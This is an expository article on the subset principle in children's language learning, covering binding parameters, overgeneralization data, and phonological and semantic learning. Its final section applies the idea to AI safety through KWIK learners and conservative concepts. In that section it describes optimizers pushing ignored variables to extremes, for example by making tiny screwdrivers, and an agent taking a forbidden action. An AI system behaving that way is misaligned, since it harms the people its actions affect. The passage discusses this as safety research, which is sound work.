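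Rasin (2021) defends a more recent version of the preference for simplicity, called minimum description length. The learner tries to minimize the combined length of the grammar and the description it gives of the data. Under the broader French rule, the description of each "parl" must record that the speaker chose to keep the "l." The narrower rule leaves no such choice to record, so the description is shorter. After enough words like *parle*, the total reduction exceeds the length that the extra condition adds to the grammar. Such a learner can arrive at the narrower rule without checking whether one language contains the other. But unlike the subset principle, this method relies on how often words occur.

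### Berwick's general rule

Robert Berwick, a computer scientist at MIT, turned these preferences into a general principle. He had already built a program that learned from positive examples, and described it in *Computational Analogues of Constraints on Grammars* (Berwick, 1980). The program acquired rules for a parser, software that works out the structure of sentences. When the parser couldn't handle a sentence, the program tried to add a rule that would let it continue.

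Berwick stated the principle in his 1982 doctoral thesis, *Locality principles and the acquisition of syntactic knowledge*, which Noam Chomsky supervised, and in a 1985 book based on it. In his formulation, the learner must never guess a language if a proper subset of it is also a possible target and fits the examples. He drew on Angluin's work for the formal justification.

Dell's preference for obligatory rules follows directly from the subset principle, since an obligatory rule allows only some of what the optional one allows. Berwick made a much broader claim, quoted by Lust, that the principle covers every constraint linguists had proposed on the order in which children learn rules. He thought this unsurprising because he considered the principle necessary for learning from positive examples. It is necessary for conservative learners, but in the halting example a learner that wasn't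 conservative broke it and still succeeded.

Berwick's formulation compares languages, meaning sets of sentences. Lust points out that other linguists compared grammars instead, and called one guess narrower if its rules were more restrictive. The two comparisons can lead to opposite predictions about where children start. A language in which verbs never have objects, with sentences like "he ate," is contained in one that also has sentences like "he ate a meal." If children start with the smaller language, they should start without objects. But a linguist may analyze "he ate" as a full sentence with the object deleted. On that analysis, the grammar without deletion is more restrictive, so children should start with objects.

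Lust argues that comparing grammars fits the evidence from children better. This comparison may describe what children do, but it doesn't guarantee, as the principle was meant to, that the learner's grammar won't be too permissive, because a grammar with more restrictive rules can still allow too many sentences.

### Parameters

Berwick's principle requires the learner to know which languages contain which others. In the 1980s, a new theory of grammar seemed to make this manageable. Chomsky and others proposed that all human languages share the same basic principles and differ in a limited number of choices, called parameters, each with two or more possible settings. One proposed parameter determines whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Learning a grammar then mostly means finding the right setting for each parameter.

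The positions of a switch don't always produce nested languages. If objects always follow the verb in one language and always precede it in another, the two languages share no sentence that contains an object. The child can therefore learn the switch's correct position from a single sentence with an object, without the subset principle.

Rita Manzini and Kenneth Wexler looked for a parameter that a learner does need the subset principle to set. They published two papers in 1987, *Parameters, Binding Theory, and Learnability* and, as Wexler and Manzini, *Parameters and Learnability in Binding Theory*. Both are about how listeners work out who a word like "himself" or "him" refers to.

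### How far away an antecedent can be

A reflexive, such as "himself," gets its reference from another phrase in the sentence, called its antecedent. In "John wants Tom to admire himself," the antecedent must be "Tom." If "him" replaces "himself," the pronoun can refer to John or to someone the sentence doesn't mention, but not to Tom.

Chomsky's binding theory explains this with two rules about a domain, a stretch of the sentence around the reflexive or pronoun. A reflexive must have its antecedent inside its domain, and a pronoun must not. In this sentence the domain is "Tom to admire" plus the reflexive or pronoun.

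The size of the domain differs between languages. Manzini and Wexler proposed a governing category parameter with five values. Under each value, the domain is the smallest phrase that contains the word, the element that governs it (usually a verb or preposition it depends on), and one further ingredient, which differs from value to value.

Five sentences show the effect. In each, "self" stands for a reflexive in some language, and the question is whether it can mean John.

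1. John drew self.
2. John liked Tom's drawing of self.
3. John told Tom to draw self.
4. John asked that Tom draw self.
5. John knows that Tom drew self.

An English "himself" can mean John only in the first sentence. In the second, "Tom's drawing of self" has a subject, Tom, so the domain ends there. The Italian reflexive *sè* can mean John in the second sentence, because its domain must include the part of a clause that carries verb inflection, which that phrase lacks. In this theory infinitives also have that part, so the domain of *sè* in the third sentence is "to draw self", and *sè* can't mean John. The Russian *sebja* can, because its domain must have tense, which an infinitive lacks.

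The fourth sentence has a subjunctive verb, the form some languages use for wishes and reports. The fifth has an indicative verb, the form used to state a fact. Icelandic *sig* can refer to a noun outside its clause if the clause is subjunctive, but not if it is indicative. Japanese *zibun* can refer to John even in the fifth sentence, because its domain extends to the main clause.

| Value | The domain must have | Example of a reflexive | Sentences where a reflexive can mean John | Sentences where a pronoun can mean John |
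|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a subject | English *himself* | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| b | inflection | Italian *sè* | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| c | tense | Russian *sebja* | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| d | indicative tense | Icelandic *sig* | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| e | main-clause tense | Japanese *zibun* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |

For reflexives, each value allows everything the previous one allows and more. If a child learning English guessed value *e* for "himself," every correct use of the word would fit, and she would never find out that "himself" can't mean John in the fifth sentence. Under the subset principle, she therefore starts at value *a*. A child learning Japanese also starts there, and moves to a later value when she hears *zibun* refer to somebody farther away in the sentence.

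The order reverses for pronouns, because a pronoun's antecedent must be outside the domain, so a larger domain rules out more antecedents. The narrowest guess is therefore value *e*, under which a pronoun can't refer to anybody else mentioned in these sentences. When a child learning English hears "John told Tom to draw him" and can see that "him" means John, she learns that the domain must be smaller.

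A positive example here is a sentence paired with its meaning. A child who hears "John told Tom to draw him" learns nothing about the domain unless she can tell from the situation who "him" refers to.

Linguists call the value a learner should try first "unmarked" and values that need more evidence "marked." *A study of the L2 acquisition of English reflexives* (Hirakawa, 1990) reports that Manzini and Wexler rank the English value as the most unmarked of the five for reflexives, and the Japanese and Korean value as the most marked. The ranking is reversed for pronouns, so "him" has the most marked value even though it has the same domain as "himself."

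Berwick had earlier considered applying the principle to the choice between reflexives and pronouns. He suggested that a child might first take an unknown word to be a reflexive, since pronouns seem to appear in a wider range of sentences. But as Lust notes, he recognized that this didn't quite follow. Reflexives and pronouns mostly occur in different places, so neither set of uses contains the other. Manzini and Wexler got their nested sets by comparing different domains for the same word.

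### The two conditions

In Manzini and Wexler's version of the subset principle, the learner sets a parameter to the value that gives the smallest language that fits the examples, meaning the one contained in all the others that fit. In Berwick's version, the learner may not guess a language if a smaller possible language also fits.

The versions agree when the languages are nested, as in the table. They can differ when the languages overlap without being nested, like the triples {1, 2, *k*}. If a learner has seen only 1 and 2, Berwick's version permits any of the triples, while Manzini and Wexler's gives no answer, because no triple is contained in all the others.

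They therefore proposed the Subset Condition, which requires that, for any two values of a parameter, one of the resulting languages contains the other. The values can then always be ranked from the smallest language to the largest, and the subset principle alone determines which value the child should start with and which she should try next.

Setting the binding parameter once for a whole language would break this condition. Moving from value *a* to value *b* would give reflexives more possible antecedents and pronouns fewer, so each language would allow something the other didn't. Umeda explains in *Anaphors and Intensifiers* that Manzini and Wexler avoided this by attaching the value to each word. A child learning English gives "himself" one value and "him" another, and can rank the values for each word separately. The drawback is that the parameter itself doesn't require "himself" and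 "herself" to have the same domain, so she might have to learn the domain separately for each.

A second condition is needed because a grammar has many parameters. Suppose turning on one switch made the language larger when a second switch was off, but smaller when the second was on. The child couldn't rank the first switch's positions until she had set the second. The Independence Principle rules this out by requiring that the containment relations between a parameter's values stay the same however the other parameters are set. Twenty two-way switches allow over a million possible grammars, but under this principle the child needs only 20 rankings.

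Manzini and Wexler's other binding parameter meets both conditions. It determines whether an antecedent can be any suitable phrase or only a subject. Umeda gives a Japanese sentence meaning "John told Bill about himself," in which *zibun* can refer to John but not Bill. The English "himself" can refer to either. Allowing only subjects gives the smaller language whatever the size of the domain, and a larger domain gives a reflexive more uses under either setting of the antecedent parameter.

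The full English and Japanese settings, however, do not produce nested languages. Only *zibun* can refer to a distant subject, and only "himself" can refer to an object. A child who confused the two settings could therefore correct the mistake from positive examples. Those examples could not correct a child who chose a third combination, which allows both distant antecedents and objects, because the language it produces contains each of the other two.

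### Do parameters really nest?

Linguists began arguing about these conditions at once. The volume that contained one of the 1987 papers also included a reply, Safir's *Comments on Wexler and Manzini* (1987). In 1995, MacLaughlin's *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle* examined a series of parameters to which linguists had claimed the principle applied. If the values of most parameters don't produce nested languages, children have little use for a rule that chooses between nested ones.

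One of those parameters determines whether a sentence needs a spoken subject. Italian speakers can say *parla*, "speaks," or *lui parla*, "he speaks," while English speakers normally need the "he," so on this point English allows fewer sentences. But English speakers also say "it is raining," with an "it" that refers to nothing, and Italian has no such word. Hearing that sentence could correct a child who wrongly took English for a language like Italian.

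Another parameter concerns whether an object must stand next to its verb. English speakers say "John often eats apples," not "John eats often apples." French speakers put the adverb between the verb and the object, as in *Jean mange souvent des pommes*, and don't put *souvent* before the verb in such a sentence. Each language has an order that the other lacks, so again positive examples can correct either guess. This would not be true if French allowed both orders, because it would then contain the English pattern.

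MacLaughlin also examined a parameter for how far a question word can move from its original place in a sentence. This parameter seems more likely to produce nested languages, because Italian permits some movements out of embedded questions that English forbids.

Linguists also disputed Manzini and Wexler's own example. *Parameter Setting and the Binding Theory* (1993) is subtitled "No Subset Problem." MacLaughlin criticized the binding parameter too, and discussed the tendency of reflexives with distant antecedents to be simple words. *Zibun* and *sig* are simple, while "himself" combines a pronoun with "self." If a reflexive's form shows how far away its antecedent can be, a child doesn't have to find the right domain by trying five values in order.

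Defenders of the principle can accept much of this, because parameters aren't the only source of nested languages. Dell's optional rule allows everything that an obligatory one does and more, and it isn't obvious that a parameter is involved. Entries in a speaker's mental dictionary can also produce nested languages. A grammar that lists "donate" with two sentence patterns allows every sentence that an otherwise identical grammar listing only one of them does, and more. If a learner guesses the larger language of even one such pair when the smaller is correct, positive examples can't correct the mistake.

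Combinations of parameters can also produce nesting that no single parameter reveals. Suppose two switches produce these languages, where each letter stands for a type of sentence:

| First switch | Second switch | Language |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | A |
| on | off | A, B |
| off | on | A, B, C |
| on | on | A, B, C, D |

Turning on either switch always makes the language larger, whatever the position of the other, so the Subset Condition and the Independence Principle both hold. Suppose the target is the language with A and B. A child who begins with both switches off and hears B has to turn one on. She can't tell which by ranking the positions of each switch separately. If she turns on the second, her language includes C, and nothing she hears will correct the mistake. Berwick's version of the principle forbids that guess, because the smaller language with only A and B also fits what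 she has heard. But to follow his version, she has to compare whole languages, and the number of languages doubles with each added switch.

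## Do languages and children fit the principle? Evidence since 1987

A child who followed the subset principle would at first avoid or reject some sentences that adults allow, and would accept them after hearing them. She would not allow sentences that adults reject, unless she had misheard something or made a slip. Researchers have looked for this pattern in children's pronouns, verbs and speech sounds, and in how children interpret sentences.

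### Pronouns and reflexives

Some of the earliest results concerned reference, the area of Manzini and Wexler's main example. Lust reviewed these results while the two 1987 papers were still in preparation and found several cases in which children did not seem to start with the smaller language.

One test involved sentences like "John saw Tom when running down the street." For adults, the runner must be John. In "John saw Tom when he was running down the street," the runner could also be Tom. A rule that fixes the runner allows fewer meanings than one that leaves the choice open, so the subset principle predicts that children start with the first rule. Lust and her colleagues asked young children to repeat sentences of the first kind, and the children often changed them into the second kind. When the children had to work out who was running, they went by the situation, as if the sentence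 had contained "he."

In a preliminary experiment by Thomas Roeper, children treated "Who does he think wears a hat?" like "Who thinks he wears a hat?" Only the second question can mean "Which people think that they themselves wear a hat?", so the children allowed a meaning that they would later have to give up.

Children also make more mistakes with "him" than with "himself." When they hear "John said that Peter washed him," they often take "him" to mean Peter. No value of Manzini and Wexler's binding parameter allows this, because even the smallest domain stops a pronoun from referring to the subject of its own simple clause. The children's guess is too permissive, and the five-step ranking doesn't explain it.

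Defenders of the binding theory replied that the mistake isn't grammatical. In a 1990 study, Yu-Chin Chien and Wexler asked 177 children between two and a half and seven yes-or-no questions about pictures. When Mama Bear was touching herself, five- and six-year-olds wrongly said yes to "Is Mama Bear touching her?" about half the time. When every bear was touching herself, they correctly said no to "Is every bear touching her?" more than four times out of five. Since the same grammatical rule makes "yes" wrong in both cases, Chien and Wexler concluded that these children knew the rule but had not learned when speakers may use a name and a pronoun for the same person. This explanation fits the under-fives less well, because they also had trouble with "every bear."

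Lust proposed keeping the subset principle but applying it only where the grammars are nested as well as the languages. In *'learning paths' instead of parameters*, an exchange on a mailing list for child-language researchers, Gordon (2014) objected to readings of this kind. He wrote that the principle is about which sentences a grammar produces, not how restrictive its rules are. He also doubted that real children use it.

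Chinese raises another difficulty. Lust cites a sentence meaning "Zhangsan thinks that Lisi knows that Wangwu has no confidence in self." The reflexive can refer to Wangwu, the nearest antecedent, or to Zhangsan, the farthest, but not to Lisi in the middle. Each larger domain in Manzini and Wexler's ranking keeps all the nearer antecedents, so a child who moved up the ranking until she reached Zhangsan would accept Lisi too, and no correct sentence would show her the mistake. Starting with the smallest domain would not help, because her hypothesis class would not contain the target.

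### How often children overgeneralize

Gary Marcus and colleagues (1992) analyzed more than 11,000 irregular past-tense forms from the recorded speech of 83 children. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), Yang gives the rate of errors like "goed" as 4.2% in that study and 8% in a 2004 study by Maslen and colleagues, who had much denser recordings of a single child.

For verbs with two objects, he cites a 1989 study by Jess Gropen and colleagues. About 5% of the children's double-object sentences used a verb that doesn't allow the pattern, and such verbs made up 14% of the different verbs the children used in it. The errors included "Jay said me no" and "You finished me lots of rings."

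Yang also searched about two million words of children's speech for adjectives like "asleep," "afraid" and "alone," which can follow a verb ("the cat is asleep") but sound wrong before a noun ("the asleep cat"). The children's average age was just under three.

| Type of error | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Regular ending on an irregular verb | "goed" | 4.2% to 8% of irregular past tenses |
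| Irregular pattern on the wrong verb | "brang" | roughly a tenth as common |
| Two objects with a verb that doesn't allow them | "I said her no" | 5% of double-object sentences |
| "Asleep" and similar words before a noun | "the asleep cat" | none in about 2,300 uses of these words |

The first and third rows measure different things, though they look similar. The past-tense rate is how often children get an irregular verb wrong when they use it in the past tense. The double-object rate is errors as a share of all double-object sentences, many of which contain verbs like "give" that allow the pattern. A child could use "say" wrongly most of the time and still have a low double-object rate.

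Errors like "Don't giggle me!" are harder to count. Melissa Bowerman collected many of them in diaries of her own daughters' speech, but a parent keeping a diary records the surprising sentences and not the thousands of ordinary ones. In a 2008 study, Ben Ambridge and colleagues instead asked children aged five to six and nine to ten, as well as adults, to rate sentences in which verbs like "laugh" and "giggle" had an object they shouldn't have. Participants rated the errors as worse with common verbs than with rare ones, and least bad with invented verbs. This suggests that hearing a verb often in its correct patterns makes people more confident that other patterns are wrong.

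Experiments with invented verbs also show that children go beyond what they have heard. Conwell and Demuth (2007) showed children a toy traveling to somebody by conveyor belt or catapult, and described the action with a sentence like "You pilked the cup to Toby" or "I pilked Petey the cup." Yang reports that children of about three could then use the verb in the pattern they had not heard. In Gropen and colleagues' experiments, seven-year-olds did this with 54.7% of short invented verbs like "moop" and 39.1% of longer ones like "orgulate." Adults extend new verbs in the same way, so the children were not making mistakes, but they were using a broader grammar than the narrowest one that fits what they had heard, which is a list of attested verbs.

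### What recovery implies

Children eventually stop saying "goed" and "said me no." If their grammars allowed these forms, children must have some way to narrow a grammar that is too broad. The subset principle would then lose much of its justification, since its purpose is to prevent errors that a learner could never correct.

One reply is that the errors come from failures of memory and were never part of the grammar. Marcus and colleagues argued that a child who says "goed" already knows "went" and knows that it rules out the regular form, but sometimes fails to remember "went" in time and adds "-ed" instead. This would explain why the errors are infrequent and why children use both forms during the same period. As the child's memory for "went" improves, the errors disappear without any change in her grammar.

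In 1989 Pinker gave a similar account of the double-object errors. A child who says "Jay said me no" may have confused "say" with "tell," which allows two objects. Yang finds this unconvincing because "say" and "tell" are among the most common verbs in English, and some of the children who made these errors were between five and seven. Confusion between two verbs also does not explain how anyone learns that "donate the museum a painting" is wrong.

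Children might also follow the principle but misanalyze what they hear. Some hear "adult" as "a dult" and say "There are three dults in our family." A child who misanalyzes a sentence can mistake a form outside the target language for a positive example, and the narrowest grammar that fits will then be too broad.

Adults also supply misleading examples. English speakers no longer form questions by moving an ordinary verb in front of the subject, but children still hear "Baa baa black sheep, have you any wool?" Yang notes that if learners change their grammar whenever a sentence doesn't fit, a single ungrammatical sentence can undo years of progress. Learners who strictly followed the subset principle would have to enlarge their grammar to include such a sentence, and no later sentence would make them shrink it.

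So some of children's errors may be due to misanalysis and noise, and not be evidence against the principle. But misanalysis and noise also mean that a child who follows the principle still needs a way either to ignore bad examples or to abandon a rule that is too broad.

### Competition between forms

The simplest way for a child to recover from an overly broad rule is for a correct form to replace the wrong one, which linguists call blocking or preemption. *The (il)Logical Problem of Language Acquisition* (MacWhinney, 1993) describes how this could work without correction from parents. A child says "goed" because it is similar to "walked" and "played." But her memory of "went" grows stronger each time she hears it, while she rarely or never hears "goed," so eventually she says "went" nearly every time.

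Baker's earlier explanation relied on the order of rules. If a specific rule for "went" always applies before the general rule for "-ed," the child will never say "goed." MacWhinney points out that a fixed order should have prevented the error, since children say "went" correctly before they first say "goed." If children instead have to learn the order, the original problem returns.

He also reconsiders the role of parents. They seldom tell a child that a sentence is ungrammatical, but they often repeat it in a better form, especially if it contains only one or two errors. On his account, the repetition helps even if the child doesn't recognize it as a correction, because it gives her another example of the correct form just when that form is competing with the wrong one.

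Blocking requires the child to assume that each meaning normally has only one form. This assumption makes "went" evidence against "goed," although it fails for pairs like "dreamed" and "dreamt." It helps much less with Baker's verbs. "Donate a painting to the museum" can't simply block "donate the museum a painting," because "give a painting to the museum" doesn't block "give the museum a painting." The child would need to notice that "give" appears in both patterns and "donate" only in the first.

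### What a missing form can show

A child who often hears "go" and knows how often other verbs appear in the past tense could expect to have heard "goed" many times by now. Its absence would be indirect negative evidence against "goed". A Bayesian learner makes a similar inference by becoming more confident in the smaller hypothesis with every example that fits both it and the larger one. Pearl's *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar* presents this kind of learner as a graded rival to the subset principle.

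Yang argues against this approach. To know what is missing, a child must work out what the larger grammar would have led her to expect, and comparing whole grammars this way may be too hard for any child. He also argues that even if she could do it, the evidence is too thin.

His test case is the group of adjectives like "asleep." In a sample of about 440,000 words spoken to children, he found twelve of them, and none occurred before a noun. But most were too rare for anyone to expect them there. "Afraid" occurred 73 times, and many of the others only once or twice. "Careful," "sorry" and "ready" were all more common than "afraid" and also never occurred before a noun. A child who took that absence as evidence would reject "a careful driver" before she rejected "an afraid cat." Treating the twelve words as a group doesn't help, because together they occurred only 143 times, less often than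 "sorry" or "careful" alone.

Preemption explains this no better. A child who hears "the cat that is asleep" might infer that "the asleep cat" is wrong, but in five million words of speech to children, only three of the twelve adjectives appeared in a relative clause like this.

Yang thinks children learn from what they hear that words like "asleep" don't go before nouns. They hear "right here," "right up," "right in the box," "right away," "fast asleep" and "wide awake," but not "right careful." So "asleep" behaves like "here" and "in the box," which don't go before nouns either. The child can transfer that restriction to "asleep" without noticing that any sentence is missing.

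His argument applies best to uncommon words. "Go" is so frequent that the absence of "goed" would be conspicuous even in a small sample.

### When a pattern is worth a rule

Yang proposes more broadly that children delay generalizing until they have enough evidence, and stop generalizing if the evidence becomes insufficient. The amount they need comes from a calculation about memory.

Suppose a speaker knows *N* verbs, *e* of them irregular. To form a past tense, she checks the irregular verbs one by one, starting with the most common, and adds "-ed" if the verb isn't among them. Each regular verb therefore takes *e* checks. Without a rule, she would search a single list of all *N* past tenses, again starting with the most common. Yang conjectures that children adopt the rule if it makes the average search shorter.

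He assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Searching the whole list then takes an average of *N*/*H*<sub>*N*</sub> checks, where *H*<sub>*N*</sub> is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. With the rule, the average is

(*e*/*N*) × (*e*/*H*<sub>*e*</sub>) + (1 − *e*/*N*) × *e*.

The first term covers the exceptions and the second covers the regular verbs. With 100 verbs, the full list takes about 19.3 checks. The rule takes about 17.1 checks if there are 20 exceptions, and about 23.3 if there are 30. The break-even point is close to *N*/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which is 21.7 exceptions for 100 verbs.

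Evidence from German offers some support for the idea that speakers check exceptions first. When Fleischhauer and Clahsen (2012) compared regular and irregular participles of similar frequency, adults produced the irregular ones 37 milliseconds faster, and children 105 milliseconds faster. Yang calls such evidence tentative. His formula counts each exception as one verb among *N*, however often people use it. Irregular English verbs tend to be very common and quick to find on the list, so giving them more weight would allow more exceptions.

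The same threshold determines when a child extends a pattern to verbs she hasn't yet heard in it. When she has heard *M* of the *N* suitable verbs in the pattern, she extends it to the rest only if *N* − *M* is less than *N*/ln *N*.

Yang applied this to Baker's problem by searching five million words of speech to children for verbs that involve causing somebody to have something, such as "give," "send" and "tell." He found 49, of which 38 occurred with two objects. The other 11 are below the threshold of 49/ln 49, or about 12.6, so the child should generalize. "Say" is one of the 11, so generalizing leads to errors such as "Jay said me no."

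As the child grows older, she learns more verbs like "donate," "explain" and "describe." Yang estimates that an adult knows about 92 verbs of this kind, and that 52 of them occur with two objects. The other 40 far exceed the threshold of about 20, so the general rule fails. The child then looks for smaller groups in which a rule still works. Of the 50 verbs with one syllable, 42 allow two objects, which is enough for a rule. Of the 42 longer verbs, only 10 do, so she memorizes those 10 and doesn't extend the pattern to "donate."

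This learner breaks the subset principle when it adopts the general rule, because a narrower rule, a list of the 38 attested verbs, would also fit. It isn't a conservative learner either, since it later abandons the general rule without hearing a sentence that contradicts it. The method resembles indirect negative evidence in that the missing verbs count against the rule, but the learner concludes only that it has too little support to use "donate" with two objects, not that doing so is ungrammatical.

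The method depends on how the child groups verbs. "Say" has one syllable, so the rule for short verbs would still allow "said me no." Yang explains why children stop making that error with a different group, verbs of communication. Only 8 of these 19 verbs occur with two objects, which is too few for a rule. He doesn't say why a child would use this group for "say" and the number of syllables for "donate."

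Direct evidence that children use the threshold is also limited. Pearl names a 2016 study by Schuler and colleagues as the main support. In it, children aged five to eight learned an artificial language with nine nouns, for which the threshold is 9/ln 9, or about 4.1 exceptions. They tended to extend a plural ending to new nouns when four of the nine were exceptions, but not when six were.

### Starting with the strictest sound pattern

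Children learn very early which sounds can go together in their language. Yang cites research in which nine-month-old American infants preferred to listen to words with English sound patterns over words with Dutch ones. Children get no negative examples of words, so a child who guesses that her language allows too many patterns won't hear anything that shows the guess is wrong.

In optimality theory, a framework that many phonologists adopted in the 1990s, a grammar is a ranking of constraints that may conflict. Markedness constraints penalize certain sound patterns, such as a word ending in "d." Faithfulness constraints penalize any change from a word's form in memory. If the ban on final "d" ranks higher, a stored "bad" is pronounced "bat." This happens in German, where *Rad* ("wheel") sounds like *Rat* ("advice"). If faithfulness ranks higher, as in English, both "bad" and "bat" are possible.

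A child learning German who started with faithfulness on top would hear only words that fit her grammar, so she would never discover that German words can't end in a "d" sound. In 1996 Paul Smolensky argued that children must therefore start with every markedness constraint above every faithfulness constraint. A child learning English can then change the ranking when she hears "bad."

Even if a learner starts with the strictest ranking, each later change could allow too much. In 2004 Alan Prince and Bruce Tesar, and separately Bruce Hayes, published learning procedures that keep faithfulness constraints as low as the examples permit. Prince and Tesar measured a ranking's strictness by counting the markedness constraints above each faithfulness constraint and adding the counts. With three markedness constraints above two faithfulness constraints, the score is 3 + 3 = 6. If one faithfulness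 constraint has to move above one markedness constraint, the score falls to 5.

With this score, the learner doesn't have to compare whole languages, but the score doesn't always identify the smaller one. Suppose a child hears both "d" and "t" at the beginnings of words. She could explain this by ranking either "preserve voicing everywhere" or "preserve voicing at the start of a word" above the ban on "d." Both rankings can have the same score, but the first also allows both sounds at the ends of words. Hayes therefore had his learner prefer the more specific constraint.

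Young children simplify many words, which seems to fit the strict starting point. Mark Hale and Charles Reiss disagreed, arguing in 1998 that children simplify words because they have trouble pronouncing them, and that children's grammars begin with faithfulness ranked highest.

In a 2003 paper, *The Subset Principle in phonology*, Hale and Reiss applied the principle to how children represent sounds. Phonologists describe a sound by its features. For example, "p" is a stop made with the lips and without voicing. A description with fewer features covers more sounds, so "stop" alone covers "p," "t," "k," "b," "d" and "g." If a child hears a rule apply to "p" and records only that it applies to stops, hearing it apply to "p" again will never correct her. She should start by recording every feature, and drop a feature only when she hears the rule apply to a sound that lacks it.

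Find-S follows the same procedure, and it can copy its first example in full only because it starts with the complete list of attributes. Hale and Reiss concluded that children likewise need the full set of features from birth, contrary to the common view that they begin with a few distinctions and add more. Their argument shows that the first record must be detailed. It is less clear that the details have to be innate linguistic features, since a child might store sounds much as she hears them and work out the features later.

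### The reading that is true in the fewest situations

Stephen Crain and colleagues applied similar reasoning to meaning. "Every horse didn't jump" can mean that no horse jumped or that not all the horses did. The second reading is true in every situation where the first is true, and in others. In a language that allows only the "none" reading, a child who guessed "not all" would find that every true use of the sentence fitted her guess. Crain and colleagues proposed that children start with the reading true in the fewest situations and add others when they hear the sentence in a situation that requires them.

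English-speaking five-year-olds do seem to prefer the "none" reading of sentences like "Every horse didn't jump over the fence." Julien Musolino, Crain and Rosalind Thornton reported in 2000 that children usually rejected such sentences when some of the horses had jumped, while adults accepted them. But the children might simply have interpreted "every" and "not" in the order they heard them. In later work, Musolino and Jeffrey Lidz found that five-year-olds accepted the "not all" reading much more often after a contrasting clause, as in "Every horse jumped over the log, but every horse didn't jump over the fence." They apparently had both readings already, and the context affected which one they chose.

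Other words seem to show the opposite order. In Gordon's mailing-list exchange, John Grinstead mentioned several studies in which children accepted "each" for people acting together, such as three girls carrying one basket. Adults tend to reject this use, and children gradually come to reject it too. MacWhinney replied that in ordinary conversation it is often hard to tell which of the two meanings a speaker intends.

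Musolino criticized the semantic version of the principle in a 2006 paper, as did Andrea Gualmini and Bernhard Schwarz in 2009. One objection is that negation reverses which reading is narrower. With three horses, the possibilities are:

| Sentence and reading | True if this many horses jumped |
|---|---|
| "Every horse didn't jump" (none did) | 0 |
| "Every horse didn't jump" (not all did) | 0, 1 or 2 |
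| "It's not true that every horse didn't jump" (none did) | 1, 2 or 3 |
| "It's not true that every horse didn't jump" (not all did) | 3 |

Suppose the language allows only the "none" reading of "every horse didn't jump," and a child has wrongly guessed "not all." If somebody says "it's not true that every horse didn't jump" after two of three horses have jumped, the child will expect all three to have jumped and can see that they haven't. A positive example has exposed an error that seemed impossible to correct. Parents may rarely say anything so convoluted, but "if" has a similar effect, and children hear it constantly. The reversal also makes the principle hard to apply. A child who always chose the reading true in the fewest situations would have to take "every horse didn't jump" to mean "none" when it stands alone and "not all" after "it's not true that."

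## The narrowest permitted set from safe demonstrations, 2016–2024

The subset principle still allows mistakes that later examples will correct. A child can speak for years with a partly wrong grammar and at worst produce odd sentences, but an agent that acts on a wrong guess about what is permitted may injure somebody the first time it does so. The principle therefore protects an agent less well than a child.

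### Correction that comes too late

Suppose an engineer knows only that a delivery robot is permitted to use the corridor and at least one of the freight lift and the loading bay. If *a* is the corridor, *b* the lift and *c* the loading bay, the hypothesis class consists of {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

The robot has one recorded run, through the corridor, which fits all three hypotheses. The subset principle rules out the largest because the two smaller hypotheses inside it also fit. Neither of those two contains the other, so both count as narrowest and the robot may adopt either.

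Suppose the robot adopts {*a*, *b*}, but the lift is too weak to carry it and the permitted set is really {*a*, *c*}. The guess leaves out *c*, so it isn't a superset error, and a recorded run through the loading bay would show that it is wrong. In Gold's setting that recording is sure to come, and the robot then counts as a successful learner, even though it may already have taken the lift by then.

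An agent that must be safe from its first action can rely only on the certified set, the behaviors that every consistent hypothesis permits. After one run through the corridor, this set covers only the corridor.

| Recorded so far | Consistent hypotheses | Narrowest hypotheses | Certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} | {*a*} |
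| *a*, *c* | {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *c*} | {*a*, *c*} |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

The two columns on the right differ only in the first row. They never differ for a class closed under intersection, because such a class has a single narrowest hypothesis, which is also the certified set. In other classes, an agent can obey the subset principle and still do something forbidden.

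Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked for guarantees nearly this strong. They wanted future AI systems to make no significant mistakes after some initial period, because high average accuracy is not enough where one mistake can be catastrophic. As a precedent, they cited KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a framework that Li, Littman and Walsh published in 2008. A KWIK learner keeps all the plausible hypotheses and gives an answer only when they agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know," and a human supplies the answer.

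A robot of this kind would drive through the corridor without asking, but would ask about the lift. If the human said no, the robot would gain a negative example without anyone riding in the lift. The KWIK framework also limits how often the learner may ask. In 2016, however, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite ones, and the guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses is correct.

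### Conservative concepts

The same paper lists eight research problems, and one of them is close to the subset principle. Taylor and her co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it the problem of conservative concepts. They worried about systems that search very hard for the best way to meet a goal, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that such a system will often push any variable its objective ignores to an extreme value.

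Their example is a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make screwdrivers. If its concept of a screwdriver doesn't restrict size, and tiny screwdrivers are cheaper, it will make tiny ones. The other objects serve as negative examples, but they don't help if none of them is a tiny screwdriver, because the system has then seen only positive examples of screwdriver size.

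Yudkowsky explained the idea at more length in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He imagines an AI that has seen five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that separates the two groups won't exclude poisoned burritos. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may teach the AI to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If a burrito with ricin is added too, the AI may still not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. A narrower concept might exclude all three, because none of the original five burritos contained anything like them.

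Yudkowsky uses a number game to illustrate the choice of how narrow a concept should be. In the game, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the target concept, and 4, 14 and 28 don't.

| Rule that fits | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

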